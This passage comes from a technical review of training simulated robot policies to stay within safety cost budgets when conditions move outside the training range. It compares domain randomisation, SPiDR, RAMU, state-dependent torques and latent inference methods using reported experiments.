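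A changed control rate can cause equally misleading failures. MiNI-Q's policy sends 50 commands a second, which means one every 10 physics steps in a simulator with 2-millisecond steps and one every 20 in a simulator with 1-millisecond steps. If someone copies the "every 10 steps" setting from the first simulator to the second, the policy acts 100 times a second. It has no direct measurement of joint speed and has to infer it from successive joint angles, which now differ by only half as much. The legs therefore appear to move at half their true speed, and the robot may stumble even though every physical parameter is at its default.

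The simplest protection against misreading a failure is to run the policy in the new engine with nominal settings before adding any perturbation, as Cha and colleagues did with their humanoid. If the robot falls in that run, the experimenter should look for a porting error or a difference between the engines before blaming the randomisation range.

### How shifted parameters and missing physics differ

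When a parameter shifts, the way the robot fails often points to the cause, as when TRON 1 fell backwards under a heavy load. Developers can then add the missing values to the training range. On the Putnam Park track, adding ice to training doubled or tripled the distance, though it didn't solve the problem completely.

A structural mismatch between simulators can't be adjusted through a single parameter. On the race car task, where the training model leaves out tyre forces, every method that As and colleagues compared went over budget except their own. One that failed was Queeney and Benosman's robust method, which performed about as well as As and colleagues' method on the four tasks from the Real-World RL Suite, where only parameters had shifted. This suggests that a method can handle shifted parameters well and still fail when the training model leaves out some of the physics, although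 a single task is weak evidence.

A policy can sometimes cope with physics missing from its training if it can sense the effects. Gu and colleagues trained one policy in a model that doesn't allow the car to slip sideways. On dry asphalt in BeamNG, where cars do slip, it still completed the lap and stayed within 9 cm of the planned path on average, as close as any other policy. It received the car's sideways speed and rate of rotation, so it could correct small slips that had never happened in training. When it received only the car's overall speed, its average error rose to 26 cm. Under the same restriction, the error of a policy trained with the physics-based model, which includes tyre forces, rose only from 9 to 10 cm.

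A training model can also contain effects that don't exist in the target. The transformer predicted recorded driving on asphalt most accurately of the three models. Its average position error after one second was 21 cm, compared with 33 cm for the physics-based model and 54 cm for the model without slipping. Yet the policy trained with the transformer steered more than four times as jerkily in BeamNG as the policy trained with the physics-based model. Gu and colleagues think the policy may have learned to exploit small quirks in the transformer's predictions. If so, varying the surface in training wouldn't necessarily have helped, because the quirks could exist on every surface.

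Many tests move a parameter outside its training range and change the simulator's physics at the same time. Returning the parameter to a value used in training helps separate the two effects, because any error that remains must have another cause. Most of Cyberdog's turning error, for example, was not caused by the shifted parameter.

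## Does training over a wider range solve the problem?

Training over a wider range can make a robot safer when the target differs in a parameter that the simulator can vary, but it can't add physics that the simulator lacks. If the range is too wide, the policy may perform worse in ordinary conditions or learn nothing useful.

### The case for widening

A wider range contains more of the target conditions a robot might meet. If training includes friction down to 0.25, a wet floor at 0.3 is inside the range, so the policy no longer has to extrapolate.

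Varied training may also teach a policy to adapt. One gait may suit a set of similar floors, but with enough variety no single gait works, so a policy with memory does better if it can tell from its first few steps how slippery the floor is. That skill might still work on floors slightly outside the training range. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), an OpenAI paper, proposes a similar hypothesis, that a network of limited size may learn a general way of adjusting because it can't memorise a separate solution for every environment in a very large set.

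The OpenAI team tested this with a robot hand that had to turn a block to one target orientation after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, ran out of time or reached 50 targets. The team trained the policies in simulation with automatic domain randomisation, which widens the ranges as the policy improves:

1. Fix every parameter at the value measured on the real robot, so that each range starts with zero width.
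2. Choose one parameter at random and set it to its current lower or upper bound. Draw the others from their current ranges.
3. Run the policy and record how many targets it reaches.
4. After enough runs at that bound, average the results. If the average is above a high threshold, move the bound outwards by a fixed step. If it is below a low threshold, move the bound inwards.
5. Keep training the policy on environments from the current ranges, and repeat from step 2.

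The table compares the resulting policies with one trained on fixed, hand-tuned ranges. The widths are averages over all parameters, calculated from the paper's entropy figures, with the smallest automatic range set to 1. Each policy had 500 trials in simulation and ten on the real hand.

| Training ranges | Relative width | Mean targets reached, simulation | Mean targets reached, real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
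| Hand-tuned | At most 1.7 | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, small | 1.0 | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, medium | 2.1 | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, large | 2.7 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, XL | 3.3 | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Automatic, XXL | 3.6 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The policies with wider ranges had also trained for longer, which explains some of the improvement. The small, medium and large policies are snapshots of a single training run after about 0.6, 4 and 14 days. The fairest comparison is between the policy with large automatic ranges and the one with hand-tuned ranges, because both trained for the same time with the same settings. On the real hand, the policy with automatic ranges reached about five times as many targets.

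The hand-tuned ranges had worked before. An older policy trained on them had averaged 18.8 targets on the real hand, but only 4.0 when the team ran it again after changing the hardware. Wide ranges can therefore protect against an outdated calibration.

These results don't show whether the policies could extrapolate. The simulated test used the hand-tuned ranges, and the larger automatic ranges probably contained most of those values. Nobody knows whether the real hand was inside any of the ranges. The team also added delays, motor backlash and random disturbing forces to the simulator and varied those too, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra physics rather than the wider ranges.

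### A race car with a wider throttle range

As and colleagues widened a training range without adding any physics. Their simulated race car has a throttle parameter that controls how fast it can drive. They trained policies with ordinary domain randomisation over throttle values of 0.4–0.6, then widened the range in three steps to 0.1–0.9, four times its original width. The policies exceeded the safety budget at every width in the test simulator, which includes the tyre forces missing from training.

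A simple calculation shows why more throttle settings may not help. In the most basic car model without tyre forces, the steering angle alone determines how tightly the car turns. With tyre forces, the tightest possible turn has a radius of

v² / (μg),

where v is the car's speed, μ is the friction coefficient and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If μ is 0.6, the car can turn within about 0.7 metres at 2 metres per second, but needs about 1.5 metres at 3 metres per second. A car without tyre forces could make the 0.7-metre turn at either speed. Changing its throttle parameter alters how soon it reaches 3 metres per second, but never makes it run wide. The policy therefore gets no practice at the mistake that is most likely to take it into an obstacle.

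Widening a range in both directions may not make a policy more cautious. Suppose a policy's cost is 25 at a throttle value of 0.5 and rises by 5 for every 0.1 increase in throttle. Its cost runs from 20 to 30 over the range from 0.4 to 0.6, and from 5 to 45 over the range from 0.1 to 0.9, but the average is 25 in both cases. If the budget is 25, the policy satisfies the constraint over either range, because the lower costs of the slow cars offset the higher costs of the fast ones.

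The throttle experiment shows that widening the training range can fail, but it covers one parameter on one task, and that parameter wasn't the main source of the mismatch. As and colleagues also focus on policies without memory, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether varied training teaches a policy to adapt. They accept that widening the range could improve safety on some problems, but they think it isn't enough when safety must be ensured, and that training then needs an explicit penalty for uncertainty.

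### Narrow, reference and wide ranges on a humanoid

Cha and colleagues compared three sets of ranges for their humanoid, TOCABI. The last row of the table gives the error in the robot's forward speed.

| | Narrow | Reference | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction and link mass, multiple of default | 0.8–1.2 | 0.6–1.4 | 0.4–1.6 |
| Added joint damping, N m s/rad | 0–1.5 | 0–2.9 | 0–4.0 |
| Change in motor strength | ±10% | ±20% | ±30% |
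| Delay, ms | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–15 |
| Forward-speed error, m/s | 0.3452 | 0.2013 | 0.2651 |

The wide ranges gave a smaller error than the narrow ones, but about a third more error than the reference ranges. Sideways and turning speeds hardly differed. Cha and colleagues explain that very wide ranges can make a policy conservative, which harms its performance in nominal conditions.

The errors appear to come from such a nominal test. The reference figure of 0.2013 is the same as the one Cha and colleagues report for domain randomisation in MuJoCo, with every parameter at its nominal value and a commanded speed of 0.8 metres per second. If the other two figures come from the same test, every parameter was within even the narrow range, and only the simulator had changed. The poor result for the narrow ranges would then suggest that varied training helps a policy cope with a new physics engine.

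But another result in the same paper makes these small differences hard to trust. In a separate nominal test in MuJoCo, also at a commanded 0.8 metres per second, the domain-randomised policies averaged only 0.42 metres per second. The table gives root-mean-square errors, which can't be smaller than the average shortfall, so the error in that test must have been at least 0.38 metres per second. The error therefore differs more between the two nominal tests than among the three sets of ranges.

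Cha and colleagues ran their out-of-range test in Isaac Gym, the simulator used for training. They widened the reference ranges by 10 per cent and ran 2,048 simulated robots for 20 seconds each. Policies trained on the reference ranges succeeded in 94.1 per cent of runs inside those ranges and 89.5 per cent in the wider test, so failures rose from 120 to 216. The paper doesn't report this test for policies trained on the narrow or wide ranges, so it doesn't show which training ranges are best for extrapolation.

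The test conditions were mostly inside the wide-range policies' own training range, so even a good result would not have shown that they could extrapolate. For example, the test's link masses went up to 1.44 times the default, while the wide training ranges went up to 1.6. A test of extrapolation would need a value outside all three ranges, such as a link mass of 1.8 times the default.

### Why larger parameters can't replace missing forces

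Cha and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why widening has limits. They show that changing a simulator's parameters has the same effect on the robot's movement as keeping the nominal parameters and adding an extra torque at the joints. The total torque is then

τ(command) + τ(extra; s, ξ),

where s is the robot's state and ξ is the set of changed parameters. The simulator's equations determine what form the extra torque can take. More damping adds a torque that opposes a joint's speed, and a weaker motor removes a fixed share of the commanded torque. Widening the ranges allows these torques to become larger, but it doesn't add torques that depend on the robot's state in a new way.

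The springs that Cha and colleagues added to the joints in testing produce such a torque, because a spring's torque depends on the joint's angle. When commanded to move at 0.8 metres per second, the domain-randomised policies slowed to an average of 0.17 metres per second with joint damping and friction at the limits of their training ranges. With the springs added, two of the three policies collapsed and the third made no forward progress. On soft, uneven ground with altered feet, the robot fell within six seconds under all three policies.

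According to Cha and colleagues, transfer succeeds only if the simulator's parameters can reproduce the real extra torque. That condition seems too strict, since a driving policy trained by Gu and colleagues corrected small sideways slips that its training model lacked. Widening the training range may help a policy tolerate missing physics, but engineers can't assume that a wide enough range will include the missing physics.

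### Training more often on difficult environments

The choice of environments within a range can matter as much as its width. Mehta and colleagues showed this with a simulated lunar lander that is harder to land when its main engine is weak. A policy trained only on engine strengths from 8 to 11 generalised better than one trained on strengths sampled uniformly from 8 to 20, even in tests across the whole wider range. The narrower range gave the policy more practice at the difficult landings.

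Engineers seldom know in advance which environments will be difficult. Mehta and colleagues propose active domain randomisation, which searches for difficult environments within fixed bounds. A group of small neural networks, called samplers, generates parameter settings. The program runs the policy once with each setting and once in the nominal environment. Another network, the discriminator, then predicts from the robot's movements which environment each run came from.

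A sampler earns a reward when the discriminator can recognise its environment, because that means the policy behaves differently there. The policy trains on the proposed environments, and all the networks update before the next round. As the policy learns to handle a setting, its movements become harder to distinguish from those in the nominal environment, so the reward shrinks and the samplers propose other environments. The update rule also pushes the samplers apart so that they don't all propose the same one.

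Active sampling improved results outside the training range without widening it. In the puck-pushing task, training used friction and damping from 0.67 to 1 times their defaults, and the test used 0.5 to 0.67. The puck kept sliding after contact in only about a quarter of the training environments. Active sampling chose the most difficult of these more often, and the resulting policies did better than uniformly trained ones in all but one region of the test. The uniformly trained policies learned useful behaviour early but later lost it.

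Active sampling also gave better and more consistent results for an arm with eight randomised parameters, tested in a held-out environment where its joints were weak. Uniform sampling rarely produces several weak joints at once, so policies trained that way get little practice in conditions close to the test. But these experiments measured task performance, not safety. The discriminator detects unusual movement, which may be harmless, and a policy can also be unsafe while moving much as it does in the nominal environment. A version meant for safety would probably need to reward the samplers for finding high costs.

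### Widening only as fast as the policy can learn

Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, propose a method that spreads out the training distribution for as long as the policy succeeds often enough. In symbols, it looks for the distribution ν that maximises

H(ν), subject to P(success) ≥ α.

H is the entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. Between fixed bounds, it is largest when every value is equally likely. The engineer defines success, for example as pushing a box to within 3 centimetres of a goal, and chooses the required success rate α.

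In each round, the program runs the policy in environments drawn from the current distribution and uses the runs to train it. It reuses those runs to estimate how often the policy would succeed under slightly different distributions, giving more weight to runs whose parameter values the new distribution would draw more often. It then selects the most spread-out distribution that is close to the current one and still meets the required success rate. If the policy is already failing too often, the program first looks for a nearby distribution on which the policy succeeds more often, which can mean narrowing the ranges again.

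OpenAI's method changes one bound at a time and needs runs at that bound. The method of Tiboni and colleagues can adjust every parameter after each round, using all the runs. They compared these two methods and LSDR, an earlier method that adjusts the training distribution to improve performance over a given reference range, on a robot arm that had to push a box with an unknown centre of mass. The simulated tests drew 17 parameters uniformly from their full ranges.

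| Training | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| No randomisation | 15.06% | 13.33% |
| Uniform over the full ranges | 0.02% | 0% |
| LSDR | 37.77% | 46.67% |
| Automatic domain randomisation | 30.45% | 26.67% |
| Entropy maximisation | 66.57% | 60% |

Training uniformly over the full ranges from the start was worse than not randomising at all. All ten policies trained that way failed to learn anything useful, even though they were tested on the same ranges. The problem seems to be learning so many variations at once, since entropy maximisation, which widthe ranges gradually, did far better over the same ranges. It also beat uniform training on six other simulated tasks, even where its distribution eventually became uniform. The results on the real arm are less precise because each method had only 30 runs, and the best two methods differed by only four successes.

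None of these tests went beyond the full ranges. They show that a policy can learn to handle more of a given range, but they aren't evidence that it will work outside that range. The same is true of most of the lander results, because the weak engines used in testing were also inside the uniform training range.

The required success rate, α, needs to be chosen more carefully when failure is dangerous. Tiboni and colleagues set α to 0.5 in all their experiments, so the distribution could keep spreading while the policy failed in half of its training episodes. They found that the resulting policies generalised well enough, and a failed push does little harm. For a walking robot, an engineer could define success as finishing an episode without a fall and within the cost budget, and set α to 0.99. The ranges would then spread more slowly and might stop sooner, but the policy would have to be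 safe in nearly all environments within them.

### Where to stop

Some environments are too hard for any policy. Tiboni and colleagues give the example of a cart that has to hold its position on a frictionless slope. If the motor's maximum force is half the cart's weight, no policy can keep the cart still on a slope steeper than 30 degrees. Mehta and colleagues found a similar limit when they first trained their lander with engine strengths from 6 to 20. Below about 8, the lander nearly always hit the ground too fast. The samplers concentrated on these almost impossible landings, and the policies were useless until the team raised the minimum engine strength.

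Even when every environment is possible, a policy may give up performance to handle more of them. In another experiment, Tiboni and colleagues defined success for a one-legged hopping robot as reaching a minimum reward, and trained it with three different minimums. With a lower minimum, the training distribution spread further and the robot's typical reward fell towards that minimum. This can be worthwhile for a robot that will work in many different places, but not for one that will always work on the same factory floor.

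Widening the training range is most useful when the simulator has a parameter for the expected difference and a policy trained directly in the target environment can stay within budget. Engineers can then extend the range towards the dangerous values in small steps, checking nominal performance after each one. If the simulator has no such parameter, they have to add the missing physics or use a training method that doesn't rely on the simulator's own parameters.

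Even if the training range includes the target, the policy may not be safe there, because the budget limits only the average cost.

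## Which other training methods keep policies safe outside the range?

Some training methods have kept simulated robots safe where ordinary domain randomisation failed, including in conditions outside the training range. But the mathematical guarantees for these methods don't cover all the conditions in which they worked in tests. Most of the guarantees assume that anything that happens in the target environment could also have happened in training, if only rarely.

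### Charging for disagreement

The cautious method that stayed within budget on all six tasks built by As and colleagues is SPiDR, short for "Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization". It adds a pessimism penalty to the cost wherever simulated environments disagree about what happens next. The reasoning is that if a movement's outcome depends heavily on the simulator's settings, the simulator may also be wrong about it. Training works as follows:

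1. Draw a set of training environments from the randomisation range. For each one, draw n more environments to serve as its ensemble.
2. In a training environment, let the policy choose an action. Simulate the next state and record the reward and cost.
3. Start every member of the ensemble from the same state, apply the same action, and record the next state that each one predicts.
4. For each number in the state, such as a joint angle, calculate the variance of the predictions. Add these variances together to get v.
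5. Replace the cost c with c + λv, where λ is the penalty weight.
6. Continue from the next state that the training environment produced, and repeat from step 2.
7. Use the records to train a policy that earns as much reward as possible while its average penalised cost stays within the original budget.

Suppose the state is just a robot's forward speed. After a gentle step, four ensemble members predict 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 metres per second, so the variance is 0.00005. After a sharp turn, they predict 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7, so the variance is 0.02. If λ is 10, five sharp turns use as much of the budget as one unsafe step, as do 2,000 gentle steps. The policy can still turn sharply when the reward is high enough, but that leaves less of the budget for everything else.

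For a cart that has to swing a pole upright, As and colleagues mapped the disagreement. It grew with the force of the motor command. When the motor was on, it was greatest with the pole near vertical, where a small difference in the push determines which way the pole falls.

The policies lost little reward on most tasks. On the humanoid, quadruped, walker and race car, they were competitive with the best performance that As and colleagues could achieve in the test environments.

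The ensemble can be small. As and colleagues tried sizes from 1 to 128 on three of the tasks. A single prediction has no variance, so with one member the method is the same as ordinary domain randomisation. With eight or more members, the policies stayed within budget on all three tasks, and larger ensembles hardly changed the reward. A variance calculated from eight predictions is typically off by about 50 per cent if the predictions follow a bell curve, but these errors largely average out over millions of training steps. With ensembles of up to 32, training took only slightly longer than it did with ordinary domain randomisation.

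### Choosing the penalty weight

The right weight λ depends on the task. As and colleagues suggest measuring v during training and choosing λ so that the penalty is about as large as the cost of an unsafe step. In the pole-balancing task, a weight of 0.6 kept the cost within budget for every width of motor-strength range they tried, but lowered the reward somewhat. For the race car, they tried weights from 45 to 65.

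Part of this difference may come from units. The formula adds variances of positions, angles and speeds as if they were the same kind of quantity. Measuring positions in centimetres instead of metres would multiply their variances by 10,000 without making the robot any less predictable.

The weight also reflects a guess about how inaccurate the simulator is. As and colleagues make their final adjustment to the weight on the real robot, where they can measure the cost. Someone who can't test on the real robot has to choose between a large weight, which may stop the robot from doing its job, and a smaller one, which may not make it safe.

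Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, retrained SPiDR on PointGoal2, where a small robot must reach a goal while avoiding hazards. In their test environments, SPiDR's average cost was 11.2, just over the limit of 10, compared with 35.9 for ordinary domain randomisation. But SPiDR earned only about half as much reward, and the robot sometimes stopped altogether to avoid costs. The penalty was apparently too strong in some situations and too weak in others. Han and Feng were presenting a competing method, so they had less reason to tune SPiDR carefully.

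### Why not just tighten the budget?

A simpler way to create a safety margin is to train with a smaller cost budget than the real one. On a real remote-controlled race car, As and colleagues tested policies trained with budgets of 7.5 and 0. The smaller budget lowered the car's real cost, but neither kept that cost within the real budget.

With a budget of 0, training never produced a policy that met the constraint, even in simulation, so the experiment doesn't show how a car with no simulated cost would have behaved in reality.

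Such a car might still have been unsafe. In a simulator without tyre forces, the cost is 0 both for a car that speeds past an obstacle with a centimetre to spare and for one that passes slowly at a safe distance. A pessimism penalty can distinguish between them where a cost budget can't, provided the ensemble disagrees more about the fast car.

A smaller budget also applies the same margin to every movement, whether the simulator predicts it well or badly. As and colleagues point out that this has the same effect as a uniform penalty. A margin large enough for the least predictable movements is larger than necessary for all the others, so the robot loses reward needlessly.

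### What SPiDR's guarantee covers

The proof by As and colleagues that SPiDR is safe assumes an ideal penalty, which nobody can calculate without data from the target. For each state and action, this penalty is a constant times the largest Wasserstein distance between the target and any environment in the randomisation range. Lemma 4.1 shows that simulation underestimates cost by at most the same constant times an average of such distances, which can't exceed the largest one. So if a policy's simulated cost and ideal penalty together fit within the budget, its real cost does too.

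This proof works for targets inside or outside the range, but it assumes that some policy can meet the penalised budget. If the mismatch is large everywhere, even standing still might exceed that budget.

In practice, SPiDR uses λv in place of the ideal penalty. A second theorem gives conditions under which, with high probability,

largest mismatch ≤ C₁v + C₂ε + √(C₃/n) + C₄/n,

where the C terms hardly depend on n, the ensemble size. The last two terms therefore shrink as the ensemble grows, but the ε term doesn't. The number ε limits the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how surprising the real next states would be to someone who expected those of the randomised simulators. The divergence is infinite if reality can produce a next state that the simulators never produce.

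Suppose a robot is trained on floors with friction between 0.40 and 1.25, where its foot slides at 0 to 0.10 metres per second after a push. On a floor with friction of 0.3, the same push makes the foot slide at 0.13 metres per second. No training environment produces that speed, so the KL divergence is infinite and the theorem sets no limit on the mismatch. Random noise in the movement would make the divergence finite, but it would still grow quickly with distance beyond the edge of the training range.

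The condition applies to outcomes, not parameters, so it can hold for some targets outside the range. For example, weaker motors in training may have produced much the same movements as a torso heavier than any the policy trained with.

The theorem also requires the ensemble members' predictions to differ at least slightly in every state. This fails if friction is the only parameter that varies, because all members then make identical predictions while the robot's feet are in the air. If the predictions always differ, a large enough λ can also cover the ε term, but choosing λ requires knowing roughly how large the real mismatch is.

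### What the ensemble can't detect

The ensemble can also miss a mismatch if training didn't vary the parameter responsible. In PointGoal2, for example, As and colleagues varied motor strength in training but not damping. When the robot coasts with its motors off, motor strength makes no difference, so the ensemble's predictions are identical and the penalty is 0, even though the robot will coast further in the test, where damping is lower.

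SPiDR still stayed within budget on that task. A likely reason is that the ensemble's predictions differ most when the motors push hard, so the penalty trains the robot to accelerate gently, and it is moving more slowly when it needs to stop. Penalising uncertainty about motor strength would then have protected the robot against low damping too. The same may be true of the race car, if the penalty for uncertainty about the throttle led it to drive slowly enough for its tyres to grip.

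This protection is partly luck. For example, a delivery robot that brakes with its motors might train only on varied motor strength. That training would penalise hard braking but not rolling downhill with the motors off. On a hill steeper than any in training, a robot that had learned to brake gently might hit something that a less "cautious" robot would have avoided.

As and colleagues checked whether the penalty was large enough in their own tests. On all six tasks, the average penalty was at least as large as the measured difference between training and test cost, though only barely on the humanoid task. They could make this check because the target was another simulator. The result supports the method for the perturbations they tested, but the penalty could be too small for a different held-out parameter.

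### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

Queeney and Benosman's RAMU (risk-averse model uncertainty) needs only one training environment and no access to the simulator's parameters, so it could learn from data recorded on a real robot.

RAMU changes how the algorithm learns to predict future cost. For each recorded step from state s to state s′, it invents five alternative next states,

s + (s′ − s)(1 + x),

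where x is a random number between −0.2 and 0.2, drawn separately for each part of the state. If a joint turned by 10 degrees in the recording, it turns by between 8 and 12 degrees in the alternatives. The algorithm estimates the future cost from each alternative, then takes a weighted average in which the worst outcome counts most. With the settings that Queeney and Benosman used, the weights are about 46, 23, 15, 10 and 6 per cent. If the five estimates are 40, 30, 25, 20 and 10, the ordinary average is 25 but the weighted average is about 32. RAMU treats reward in the same way, giving the most weight to the lowest estimates.

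The table gives average results over five tasks. Reward and cost are relative to standard safe training in one environment. In adversarial training, a second policy takes over the robot's controls 5 per cent of the time to make it unsafe.

| Training method | Cases within budget | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safe training | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomisation, same parameter as test | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
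| Domain randomisation, different parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| RAMU | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Adversarial training | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

RAMU did much better than domain randomisation that varied the wrong parameter, which is the fairer comparison when nobody knows what will change. It also did slightly better than domain randomisation that varied the right parameter, even though RAMU did not vary it. Adversarial training was about as safe, but it deliberately uses dangerous actions, so it is unsuitable for training on a real robot. RAMU still exceeded the budget in a fifth of cases, and each test changed only one parameter.

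Queeney and Benosman prove that RAMU is equivalent to preparing for the worst case within a set of distributions. These distributions can make bad outcomes more likely than the random stretching does, but can't include outcomes that the stretching never produces. The guarantee therefore covers a 10 per cent change in a joint's movement, but not a 50 per cent change.

This may be why RAMU failed on the race car. In a simulator where a car never slides sideways, its sideways slip is 0 before and after every step, and scaling a change of 0 by any percentage still gives 0. RAMU can make the car turn a little more or less than it did in the recording, but it can't make it skid. As and colleagues suggest combining RAMU with domain randomisation, which would add variety but not the missing tyre forces.

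### Random torques that depend on the robot's movement

Cha and colleagues try to supply such missing forces without knowing what they are. A change in a simulator's parameters has the same effect as an extra torque at the joints, so they add torques directly instead of varying the parameters.

At the start of each training episode, the program fills a small neural network with random weights, which stay the same until the episode ends. At every step, the network receives the simulated robot's state, including its joint angles, speeds and foot contacts, and outputs an extra torque of up to 50 newton metres for each joint and a force of up to 80 newtons on the body. Within an episode, the same state always produces the same extra torque. In one episode a knee might resist bending, as if it contained a spring, and in the next it might lose strength whenever the other foot is on the ground.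 The network itself is not trained, and is there to give the policy different, strange physics in each episode.

Cha and colleagues keep the task learnable in two ways. Half of the simulated robots receive no extra torques, so the policy also practises in ordinary conditions. The networks also have no constant terms, so they produce no torque when the state is all zeros. This reflects an assumption that simulators are most accurate when a robot is at rest in its default posture and not touching anything.

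For comparison, they trained some policies with random forces that don't depend on the robot's state. The table shows the average forward speed of their humanoid, TOCABI, in MuJoCo when the commanded speed was 0.8 metres per second.

| Training method | Default settings | Highest damping and friction | Springs in the joints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Random forces | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.06 |
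| State-dependent torques | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

The springs probably exposed even the new method's policies to larger torques than any in training. At 250 newton metres per radian, a spring reaches the 50 newton metres used in training when the joint is about 11 degrees from its starting angle, and legs often bend further than that in walking. The policies still kept walking, at just under half the commanded speed. All three policies trained with state-dependent torques also walked for the full minute on the soft ground where every domain-randomised policy had fallen.

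In Isaac Gym, policies trained with state-dependent torques did better than policies trained with domain randomisation, even though they had never trained with varied friction, masses or motor strength. Their robots stayed up in 99.7 per cent of runs within the domain-randomisation ranges and 98.4 per cent in the widened ranges, compared with 94.1 and 89.5 per cent for domain randomisation. Delay was the only listed parameter that changed in their training, so even the first test contained many perturbations they had not trained on, while the domain-randomisation policies had trained on exactly those ranges.

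The size of the advantage is uncertain. The domain-randomised policies were already slow at MuJoCo's default settings, so part of their trouble with the springs may have come from the change of simulator. Cha and colleagues also measured speed and falls without setting a safety budget. A policy that stays upright through large, violent corrections would do well in these tests but could exceed a limit on joint movement.

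### Working out the dynamics from experience

If the target environment turns out to be harmless, a cautious policy performs worse than it could have. A policy that can recognise its surroundings needs less caution. Han and Feng illustrate why recognition matters with two environments in which the same state calls for different actions. On a dry road, for example, a car may have to brake hard, while on ice the same braking would make it skid. A policy that can't tell the roads apart will do badly on at least one of them, however long it trains.

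The method describes the environment with a short list of numbers, z, which the policy receives along with the current state. An encoder network takes each recent step (the state, action, next state, reward and cost) and produces a rough estimate of z with a margin of uncertainty. The program then combines the estimates, giving more weight to the more certain ones. If 100 steps each give an estimate with the same uncertainty, the combined estimate is ten times as precise as any one of them. During deployment, the policy's network stays fixed and only z changes.

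At first the robot has little data and z may be badly wrong, so the policy needs to be cautious. Han and Feng train a second network to predict the whole distribution of future costs. A setting called η determines how much of that distribution the policy uses. If four futures with costs of 2, 6, 10 and 22 are equally likely, the average cost is 10. With η at 0.5, the policy uses only the worse half, which averages 16. As data accumulates, the program lowers η and the policy becomes less cautious.

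They prove that, without extra caution, the expected cost is at most

d + L × (error in z),

where d is the budget and L is the most that cost can change per unit of error. If caution reduces the cost by at least the second term, the policy stays within budget. They also prove that a suitable η exists once the robot has collected enough data, but this leaves the first moments of deployment without a guarantee. A robot that can fall over in its first second may need one then.

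In the PointGoal2 test, the method had an average cost of 8.9, below the limit of 10, and earned about 14 per cent more reward than SPiDR. It earned 40 per cent less than domain randomisation, which far exceeded the limit. In a driving task, where a car had to follow another without hitting it, the method's average cost was 16.8 against a limit of 20. SPiDR also stayed within the limit, at 18.5, but domain randomisation slightly exceeded it, at 21.6. When Han and Feng removed the cautious start in PointGoal2, the robot exceeded the limit at first and became safer as its estimate of z improved.

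### Does this inference work outside the range?

Han and Feng's theory assumes that the real environment belongs to the distribution used in training, but they also ran experiments with mild, medium and high departures from the training conditions. Costs generally rose as the departures grew but stayed below the limit at all three levels.

These results are encouraging, but the method has a weakness outside the range. Suppose an encoder has trained on friction down to 0.4 and the robot walks onto a floor at 0.3. The encoder will probably estimate 0.4 at best. After another thousand steps it will give the same estimate with greater confidence, because combining more estimates always shrinks the uncertainty, even if they are all wrong in the same way. The schedule for η has the same problem. Han and Feng calibrate it in simulation according to how much data the robot has collected, so the robot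 becomes less cautious on schedule whether or not z describes its surroundings. A safer schedule would also check how well z predicts the robot's latest movements, and keep η high if the predictions are poor.

A changing environment causes a similar problem. For example, data from a dry road still influences z after the car reaches ice. Han and Feng treat the environment as fixed during deployment and suggest adding a detector for sudden changes.

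The experiments by Cha and colleagues show that memory alone isn't enough to keep policies safe outside the training range. All of their policies had the same kind of memory and learned to reconstruct hidden information about the simulation from it. Yet on soft ground, only training with state-dependent torques kept every policy upright, and those policies followed their commands better after 25 seconds. What a policy can infer seems to depend on how varied its training was. A robot that has experienced many unfamiliar torques may learn to estimate the torque it needs to counteract, even if it can't identify the cause.

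### Training in several simulators

Another way to add variety is to train one policy in several physics engines. Each engine has its own errors, such as MuJoCo's slightly soft contacts, and a policy that exploits an error in one engine will lose reward in the others. Using several engines also varies parts of the physics that adjusting one engine's parameters cannot change.

The benefit of training in several engines is limited by the simplifications they share. If none of them models a battery, for example, the policy will get no practice with falling voltage. The policy can also learn to cope with errors that were introduced when the robot's model was moved from one engine to another and that exist nowhere else.

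Speed is another obstacle, since accurate simulators can be thousands of times slower than those built for training. One solution is to do most of the training in a fast simulator and finish in an accurate one. The SPiDR paper, by As and colleagues, cites a 2023 method by Kai-Chieh Hsu and collaborators that refines a policy this way before deployment. SPiDR itself is designed to avoid the computation that the intermediate simulator requires.

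To find out whether training in a second engine helps, researchers would have to train one policy in PhysX and another in both PhysX and MuJoCo, then compare them in a third engine.

### Comparing the methods

No experiment has compared all of these methods on the same tests, and most of the evidence for each comes from the team that proposed it.

| Method | What it depends on | Effect on performance | Evidence outside the range |
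|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller budget | A margin at least as large as the cost underestimation | Caution even where the simulator is accurate | Over budget on a real race car |
| SPiDR | Disagreement where the simulator is wrong, and a large enough weight | Small loss on most tasks; half the reward of domain randomisation in Han and Feng's test | Within budget on six tasks; slightly over in Han and Feng's test |
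| RAMU | Target movements that resemble stretched training movements | Slightly more reward than standard safe training | Within budget in 80% of cases; over budget on the simulated race car |
| State-dependent torques | Missing forces no larger than those in training, or not much larger | No loss found at default settings | Kept walking with springs and on soft ground; no safety budget |
| Inference with a cautious start | A target similar to the training environments, and cost measurements during use | 40% less reward than domain randomisation on PointGoal2 | Within the limit at three levels of departure |

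SPiDR has the most relevant evidence for a robot with a strict safety budget, because it has met such a budget both when parameters shifted and when the simulator lacked part of the physics. RAMU is more practical if the simulator's parameters can't be varied. State-dependent torques did best against forces that the simulator couldn't produce, but their effect on safety costs still needs to be measured.

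The methods could also be combined. For example, adding a different random torque network to each member of SPiDR's ensemble would make the members' predictions for a coasting robot differ even if nobody had varied its damping. The penalty would then also apply to many safe movements, so the robot would probably earn less reward.

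## Does a result in a second simulator predict the result on the real robot?

A test in a second simulator can often show which of two very different policies will do better on the real robot. It is less reliable for predicting a policy's real-world score, and there is little evidence that it can show whether the policy will stay within a safety budget.

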